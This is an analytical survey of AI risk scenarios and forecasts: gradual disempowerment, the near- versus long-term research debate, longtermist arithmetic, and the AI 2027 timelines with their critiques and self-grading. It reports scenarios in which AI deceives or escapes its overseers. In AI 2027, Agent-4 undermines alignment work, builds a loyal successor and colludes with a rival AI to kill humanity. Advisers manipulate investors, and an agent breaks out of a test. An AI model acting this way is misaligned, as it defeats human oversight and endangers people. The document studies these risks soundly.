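In the discussion of Critch's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, everyone could have an expert adviser, and honest advisers would warn governments where competition was leading. A few major powers could then regulate their own firms and put pressure on smaller countries, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Critch replied that the decline might come in steps too small to make leaders act. A business culture focused only on output could spread within one country, give it an advantage and force other countries to copy it, without any single event that would prompt a summit.

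Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with fast-moving negotiations. A delegate could tell a former lorry driver in the invented country exactly how the tax cut would hurt him, but it could not give him bargaining power once the government no longer needed his work or his taxes. Honest advice is therefore most useful early, while people can still act on it.

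Christiano also doubted that firms and people who cared about human welfare would fall behind quickly, because looking after people would cost very little in a rich economy. He imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of her income while everybody else saves 99 per cent. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, though simple compounding gives a fall of about a third. Either figure is reassuring only for people who have savings to invest.

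Owners and voters would also keep their legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the writer Beren Millidge, in which England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and many stayed rich, so the example fits the milder outcome better than the severe one. Christiano saw a different weakness in ownership, which is that investors in hugely profitable companies might try to use the money to change the world while AI advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

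Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in whose version manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms weaken society until it collapses. In both, he argues, changes only reinforce the danger, whereas people react to what they expect. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can cause a run on it, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it long before it can. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, which might come even if the technology never did.

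This is a fair criticism of the smooth decline in these scenarios, but it overstates how far they ignore opposition. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would defeat them. Christiano expected populist movements for reform, but thought they would be badly aimed. Jedlička offers his historical comparisons only as illustrations, and they show that people can redirect a technology, but not that they would succeed in this case. A violent conflict over AI could also give governments another reason to automate their armies.

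### What each scenario asks of researchers

Someone who expects a sudden takeover will try to make the first superintelligence safe. The other scenarios call for different work:

| Scenario | Main research task |
|---|---|
| Measurable goals | Find ways to judge AI work whose real results are hard to score |
| Influence-seeking systems | Design tests that a deceptive system cannot game, and keep vital services able to run without AI |
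| Drexler's services | Limit tasks and resources, and have separate systems check one another |
| Critch's firms | Study how many AI systems behave together, and design rules that ease competition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Measure human influence, and build institutions that serve people without needing their labour |
| Jedlička's social conflict | Study how public expectations and political movements change the course of AI |

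Christiano and Critch disagreed about where one more researcher would do the most good. Critch argued that companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so a newcomer who cares about extinction should study the interactions among many AI systems and their owners. Christiano thought aligning individual systems was still the easiest way to reduce the danger. Shulman agreed with him and added that well-aligned AI could later do much of the research on cooperation. The disagreement depends largely on whether people with honest AI advisers would manage to bargain with one another, which nobody has yet been able to test.

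Drexler's scenario also conflicts with the later ones over how much control firms would give up. Drexler claims in a section heading that competition provides "little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". For example, a board may lose little by spending a week choosing between merger plans drafted by AI. If this is true of major decisions in general, keeping people in charge of them puts firms at little disadvantage, and a law requiring it could work. But companies will look for ways around such a law if Kulveit and colleagues are right that human oversight makes firms uncompetitive.

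To detect gradual loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. They want taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps because countries that refuse them would grow faster. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. It places much of the necessary work outside the laboratory, in managing how AI enters society and meeting people's basic needs.

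## Should the far future set today's research priorities?

The scenarios of gradual loss of control start from AI systems that firms and governments already use, whereas Bostrom's singleton requires machines that nobody has built. By the late 2010s, researchers on the social effects of AI had split in a similar way. Some studied harms that were already happening, such as privacy breaches and algorithms biased against minorities. Others worried about future AI with broad superhuman abilities, and the two communities had little to do with each other.

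Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about present policy because the rules, research directions and working relationships established now could strongly affect what happens later. For example, a regulator that hires engineers to check recruitment software for bias will have inspectors and legal powers that it could later use to oversee much more capable systems. People working on present harms could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans that the long-term community was producing.

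### Four meanings of "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which they thought ran four questions together:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now or far into the future?
- **Certainty:** does anybody understand the problem well yet, or is it speculative?
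- **Extremity:** does the work cover harms of every size or only the very largest?

Each is a matter of degree, and a project can score high on one and low on another. Two invented projects show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Will today's mortgage software widen the wealth gap between racial groups by 2075? | Could an AI agent more able than its developers escape their control in its first week of use? |
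|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Much more advanced |
| Impacts | Decades away | Immediate, once the system exists |
| Certainty | Researchers can measure bias now, but not its effect in 2075 | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious harm to millions of people | Possibly human extinction |

A foundation that invited "long-term" proposals could reasonably receive both proposals. The mortgage study looks further ahead, yet most people would call it near-term because it concerns ordinary software. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the usual labels had led researchers to neglect questions about the lasting effects of current systems, and they placed most of their own work in this area.

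The labels also obscured what people disagreed about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom had not claimed it was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance.

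Much of the hostility over this question may come from the conflict between focusing on the most certain harms and focusing on the most extreme ones, since the worst imaginable harms are usually the ones people understand least. Moral views also affect research priorities. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off people first may choose to study social justice however likely they think a catastrophe is.

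### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers studying AI's present harms thought such warnings made their work harder. The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI policy, leaving out other communities.

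The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a blog post that politicians can use a distant danger to divert attention from their failure to deal with present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises his post. An essayist in Undark, a science magazine, wrote that "money and attention are finite" and noted that the signatories of the extinction statement had themselves used the word "priority".

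The argument that concern about the far future takes attention from present harms is strongest when applied to institutions. A parliament may have only a few days a year for AI, a government may employ only a few dozen people who understand the technology, and a foundation has a fixed budget. If the parliament spends one of those days on superintelligence, it cannot spend it on a family whose housing application an algorithm wrongly rejected. Independent experts are also scarce. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories or from academics who depend heavily on industry money. Technology firms may even welcome a debate about the far future, because a rule that applies only to machines nobody has built costs them nothing today. These points can hold even if everyone involved is sincere and the danger of extinction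 is real.

The argument that attention to extinction distracts from present harms could be right about institutions but wrong about individuals. A parliament has limited time, but a person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Someone who reads about extinction may become more suspicious of AI in general, and so more worried about biased algorithms too.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

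Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

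Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
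|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should have been negative, but only one is, a fall of 0.42 points in May. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in June with a larger sample. A rough calculation from their June figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, which is consistent with a small distraction but not a large one. It might matter that each participant rated a single statement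 of each type in May but all of the statements in June.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Five headlines are very little exposure, however, and years of alarming coverage might affect people differently. The participants were also paid survey-takers, balanced for gender and ideology, rather than a random sample of either country.

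### Money, expertise and legislative time

A legislator who reads such headlines may stay just as worried about biased algorithms but have no time left to hold a hearing on them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) count Hoes and Gilardi's work as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regard the effects of such headlines on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

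Swoboda and colleagues looked for such effects and found little sign of them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Organisations that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding, and public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. The clearest counterexample was the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, which concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues considered this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with global warming before local air pollution.

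One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so a sceptic might want an independent view. A bigger problem is that these examples show what institutions did, not what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and after the extinction statement it holds ten, eight of them about present harms. Without the extinction warnings, it might have held ten hearings on present harms, or only five if the warnings were what made AI a political subject. We can't tell which from the number of hearings. Even the Californian veto does not show that the bill diverted no attention, since legislators had already spent time on it.

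A better test would compare similar institutions that heard the warnings at different times and follow their staff, budgets and agendas for several years. Without such a study, the institutional argument remains plausible but unproven. Some trade-offs are real either way. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing bias and toxic language from training data might do nothing about existential risk, even though it makes sense on some views of present harm.

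### Knowing too little to act

Some critics would object to long-term research even if money were unlimited, because they doubt that anyone knows enough to do it well. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts the need to forecast near-term AI developments, but argues that the unknowns grow exponentially further ahead, which makes planning around longer-range forecasts impractical. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

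The objection matters most to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists often argue from the number of people who could live in the future. If eight billion people are alive at any one time, each lives for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years, then about 100 trillion people have yet to be born. Reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in a million would be worth 100 million lives on average, far more than most present-day projects could save. Longtermists need scenarios because nobody has a record of how a decision affects people a million years later. A scenario can at least suggest which decisions might still matter then, such as who controls the first superintelligence.

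There is little evidence about how well people forecast even a few decades ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and his colleagues checked predictions that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. These were clearly defined events with precedents, whereas superintelligence has no precedent. Forecasters also tend to place human-level AI about twenty years away, no matter when they are asked.

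Even with a good forecast, people might not know what to do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless kind of ignorance from a serious one. If you help a stranger across the road, you hold up traffic, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. One of them might become a tyrant and another a great doctor. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so you can ignore both possibilities. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have good reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions, and no way to weigh them. Publicly warning about superintelligence could lead to sensible rules or start the race that Nature warned about, and you would be guessing if you assumed that these effects cancel out.

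This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies a project by its effects in a million years. It also applies to work on present harms, because a campaign against biased software changes the far future in ways nobody can foresee. People who set aside effects they cannot foresee would keep working on present harms. They would also have a reason to study a possible AI disaster in the 2030s, if they could say anything useful about it.

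Thorstad objects to the arithmetic itself. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he pointed out that people who think extinction is likely this century cannot simply assume that humanity will last a million years if it gets through. Suppose that each century counts as one unit if humanity survives it, and that a project can cut this century's risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent. The value of the project depends on how dangerous the later centuries are:

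| Risk in each later century | Expected value if humanity survives this century | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 2 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 20 centuries |

In the top row, the project is worth a tenth of everything people value in a century. That is a great deal, so the project may still be excellent, but it is far less than the astronomical figures longtermists often quote. Those figures depend on the assumption that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards.

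AI itself might make the later period safe. A well-designed superintelligent singleton could perhaps prevent wars, pandemics and rival AI systems for as long as it lasted. But a longtermist who argues this way uses one of the most disputed scenarios as a premise, and so cannot also cite the size of the future as independent evidence that the scenario deserves attention.

### High stakes, lasting decisions and short timelines

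The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to Nature with a safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. The day before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price considered even the airline rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everybody.

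He accepted that the rule could paralyse people, because if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. But he argued that this objection does not apply to AI, because the experts who warn about it do not give tiny probabilities. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

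Price's rule is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger without studying it, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do. A captain warned of icebergs can be fairly sure that slowing down makes the ship safer. But a government worried about superintelligence might fund safety research, ban large models or try to build superintelligence before its rivals do, and any of these could make matters worse. The high stakes do at least justify paying people to find out which option is safest.

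Another reply is that some present decisions will be hard to reverse. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, whom Price quotes, wrote that technology can show "strong path dependence", so that decisions made now restrict later choices. A government that has come to rely on taxes from AI firms, for example, may find it too expensive to tighten the rules on them.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* extends this idea to the very long term. It estimates that the range of possible futures, measured by how good or bad they are, will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. If so, some present choices will have lasting effects, although critics of longtermism often suppose that such effects fade over time. But the figure is one person's judgement. Many laws and technical standards have lasted for decades, but no historical example can show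 whether anything will last for a million years. Possible lock-in is also a reason for caution, since a badly designed rule could be locked in as easily as a good one.

The simplest reply is that concern for people alive today could justify most of what people call long-term AI research. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, explained that many AI researchers fear a loss of control within this decade or the next few. If AGI arrives in about 2033, as Metaculus forecasters expected in early 2026, someone who is 40 now will be 47. For a reader who takes the survey at face value, a five per cent risk to eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is an overwhelming reason to reduce the danger. At a hundredth of that probability, the figure is still 4 million. This justification depends on the dates and probabilities, though, and someone who expects no such system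 before 2100 would have to appeal to the interests of people not yet born.

Longtermism still makes a difference to some choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war is only slightly worse for people alive today, but a longtermist considers it enormously worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. A longtermist might spend much more than other people would on refuges that could restart civilisation, or on rules for settling space. Caring about the far future makes little difference to research on keeping a powerful AI system under control in the 2030s.

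### Harms that belong to both camps

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposes studying the next 5 to 15 years as a compromise. The proposal is based on the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects early on and cannot easily change them once they are visible. For instance, researchers noticed racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole only after courts had begun to use it. Researchers may be able to use current trends to study effects up to 15 years away, while there is still time to act. For the same reason, the paper favors actions that would do good in many scenarios over preparations for a sudden arrival of human-level AI.

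By 2025, some organisations that work on present harms were also objecting less to considering the long term. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes risks on every timescale seriously, but rejects AGI as the sole focus when highly capable models already need regulation. Campaigners worried about catastrophe had practical reasons to focus more on present concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. If they are right, a campaign for stricter control of advanced AI may gain more support by talking about jobs or children, and so compete less with campaigns about present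 harms.

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 have made the boundary harder to draw. If an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, that company has suffered an ordinary security breach and can call the police and its insurer. But the breach is also evidence about whether developers can contain systems that act on their own, which is the main question for people worried about loss of control. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the AI is current, the harm is immediate and well documented, and its scale is modest, but what people conclude from it about later systems is uncertain and possibly extreme.

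Such a case weakens the objection that work on control is too speculative to be useful. Investigators can read the agent's records, find out which safeguard failed, and test a better one on the next system. The case does not show that a more capable agent would want to seize power or could succeed. An argument for either claim still depends on a scenario, though the scenario can now start from a real incident.

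The two communities can cooperate without settling this question. *Bridging the gap* proposes that they use an idea from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a law might require companies to report every case in which an AI agent does something its operators had forbidden. A consumer group might want the reports so that victims can claim compensation, and a safety researcher might want them as early signs of a loss of control, even if the two disagree about superintelligence. Dividing a research budget this way is harder. A council with money for ten more studies has to decide how many to fund on biased lending and how many on the containment of agents, and people who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe will probably give different answers.

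## Dated forecasts and how they have fared, 2021–2026

How a council should divide its research money depends partly on how soon very capable AI could arrive. A few writers have estimated this in scenarios whose early dates have passed, so readers can compare the scenarios with events.

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of the next five years, for a workshop on such stories. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he later admitted in his introduction to *AI 2027* that he had "chickened out" and published only the years up to 2026.

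The successes in the table come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and the misses come from *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Prediction in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models work through problems in written steps ("chain of thought") | Correct |
| Models do better when they can use more computing power on each question | Correct |
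| Developers spend $100 million on a single training run | Correct |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda increases | The increase did not materialise |

In two of the three misses, the event came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The record is good for a post written more than a year before ChatGPT. But Kokotajlo and Alexander chose which predictions to list, and people still read the post because it did well. If a hundred people had written five-year histories in 2021, the best of them might look impressive even if nobody had much foresight.

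### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner based his case for an American lead in superintelligence on a forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027. He reached it by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the growth of effective computing power. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms had contributed a similar yearly gain. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years.

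Aschenbrenner wrote that models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever secondary-school pupil in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected a similar jump by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, memory and time to think, so that it works more like a colleague than a chatbot. He thought it quite plausible that such a model could do an AI researcher's job, and that millions of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

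Analysts can estimate the growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, but they cannot measure a model's ability in school ages. A model that passes a pupil's exams may still be unable to finish a week's work without help, so there is no way to tell how much more capable another 10,000-fold increase would make it. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger than one based on chip prices alone, since he also counted progress in algorithms. He accepted that budgets could not keep growing so fast, and expected progress to slow considerably if AGI had not arrived by around the end of the decade.

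*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims in mid-2026. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind and much cheaper. AI revenue was also well short of the $100 billion a year he had sketched. His main forecast was still open, since coding agents had become strong but nobody had shown one doing research on its own from start to finish.

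### How AI 2027 was written and what happens in it

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, he and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, which continues his earlier story past the arrival of superintelligence. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team said its goal was "predictive accuracy" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

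The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that concentrates on AI systems that can speed up AI research. Its agents are unreliable in 2025 but improve quickly. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal one of its best models. OpenBrain then passes four milestones within a year, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, uses to work out how fast events would move:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed of software research, compared with people working alone |
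|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best human AI researcher's work, again faster and in many copies | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's ability | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Nearly all intellectual work far better than the best humans | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

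To get the dates, the forecasters first guessed how long people would need to cross each gap without AI's help: about four years for the first, nearly two decades for the second, and nearly a century for the third. They then divided each estimate by the speed-up from AI, which rises along the way. A year of research takes about two weeks at 25 times the normal speed and less than five hours at 2,000 times. The last gap, nearly a century of human work, therefore takes less than two months.

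The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. If the last gap required a thousand years of human research instead of a hundred, it would take almost a year and a half to close with the same speed-ups. The forecasters accepted that they had to rely on intuition, because there "simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their latest model, Agent-4, is pursuing its own goals and undermining their work on alignment. The news leaks, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model when a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

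In the "race" ending, the committee lets development continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. The successor wins the trust of politicians and the army, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that benefits both AIs and harms humanity. Robots take over more and more of the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

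In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. They replace it with models that reason in plain English, which makes deception easier to catch. The government pools the computing power of several American companies to preserve the country's lead. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want, and people survive, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history. The authors wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They did not mean it as advice; their recommendations came later, in *AI 2040*.

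### The year in the title

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but it was not their median, the year by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of having arrived. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 45 per cent spread over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

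According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities were slower. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added an explanatory note to the website.

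### Criticism of the timeline model

A separate model produced the date of the first milestone using METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a system with a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability succeeds at four out of five tasks that take such a person an hour. The AI 2027 team extended the trend in time horizons until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

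In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. His main target was an option in the model under which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The table shows what this does if the first doubling takes five months:

| Doublings still needed | Time if every doubling takes five months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
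|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 14 | 70 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50 months |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. An AI system that needs 20 doublings instead of 10 to reach the target horizon starts with a horizon about a thousand times shorter, yet it reaches the target only 11 months later. Critics therefore complained that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI already was. Eli Lifland, a co-author, replied that changing the starting horizon could move the median from 2027 to as late as 2035, although the most likely year stayed around 2027 or 2028.

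AI 2027 gave reasons for its faster curve. Someone who can manage a two-year project probably needs few skills beyond those for a one-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require new ones. Human experts can also keep working on a problem almost indefinitely, while a horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite. These arguments make some acceleration plausible but don't establish the figure of 10 per cent. Titotal also showed that several very different curves fitted the few data points about equally well, so a reader could accept the data and still doubt an early intelligence explosion.

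Lifland answered that forecasts often have to include intuitive estimates and can still be useful. He accepted some of the corrections. A graph the authors had shared also mistakenly showed a faster path than their model implied. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

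The team later replaced the model and added other methods. One of these, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. By then, either the trend will have broken or AI will have transformed the economy.

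By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed with much of the criticism of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that nobody knew what horizon would be long enough, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve could produce vastly different dates. They now preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. If the gain doubles at regular intervals, they will work 2 times as fast, then 3 times, then 5. The forecasters extend this series to the speed they expect from an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. This method avoids the question of horizons, but it depends on how accurately programmers can judge their own speed. Programmers in METR's experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed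 them down.

### Why a detailed story can be unlikely and still informative

Even a perfect timeline model would leave the rest of the story open to doubt. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that detail makes a story less likely to be true, but values the detail because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine. In the earlier example, a ten-step story had an 11 per cent chance of coming true even though each step was 80 per cent likely once the previous ones had happened.

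The steps of an AI scenario are not independent. Automated coding, automated research and rapid revenue growth all become more likely if current methods keep improving. Suppose the methods are equally likely to keep improving or to stall, and a scenario has ten steps. Each step is 95 per cent likely if the methods keep improving and 65 per cent likely if they stall, so its overall probability is 80 per cent. The probability that all ten steps happen is about 60 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, or about 31 per cent overall.

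| | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any one step | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of all ten | 11% | 31% |
| Chance of the last five, once the first five have happened | 33% | 69% |

The last row shows why a scenario's early predictions are worth checking. If the steps share a cause, five successes in a row make it about 87 per cent likely that this is a world in which the methods keep working, so the later steps become much more likely too. Five successes would not change the probability of the sixth if the steps were independent.

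This applies only to steps that share a cause. Success in predicting OpenAI's revenue is some evidence about automated coding, since both depend on how useful the models are. It is hardly any evidence about what goals a future model will have or how a committee will vote. *AI 2027* also has far more than ten steps, so the chance that every detail comes true is tiny. It is one of a very large number of possible stories. In others, the spies fail, a Chinese company leads, or the superhuman coder arrives in 2034.

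### The authors grade their first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
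| Annual revenue of the leading company at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over the closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The grade for their time-horizon prediction depends on the path chosen for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path in the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path in the faulty graph. The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they did not want one topic to count for so much. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the lower grade; a simple average of the predictions would have given 75 per cent.

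The measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, was well below the average. The authors estimated that the speedup was only about 17 per cent of what they had predicted for that point. The scenario's events of 2027 depend on this speedup, whereas revenue and data centres can grow on schedule without it.

At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that new data put the pace at "more like 75%". Without the adjustment for slower growth, the takeoff would then run from about August 2027 to December 2028.

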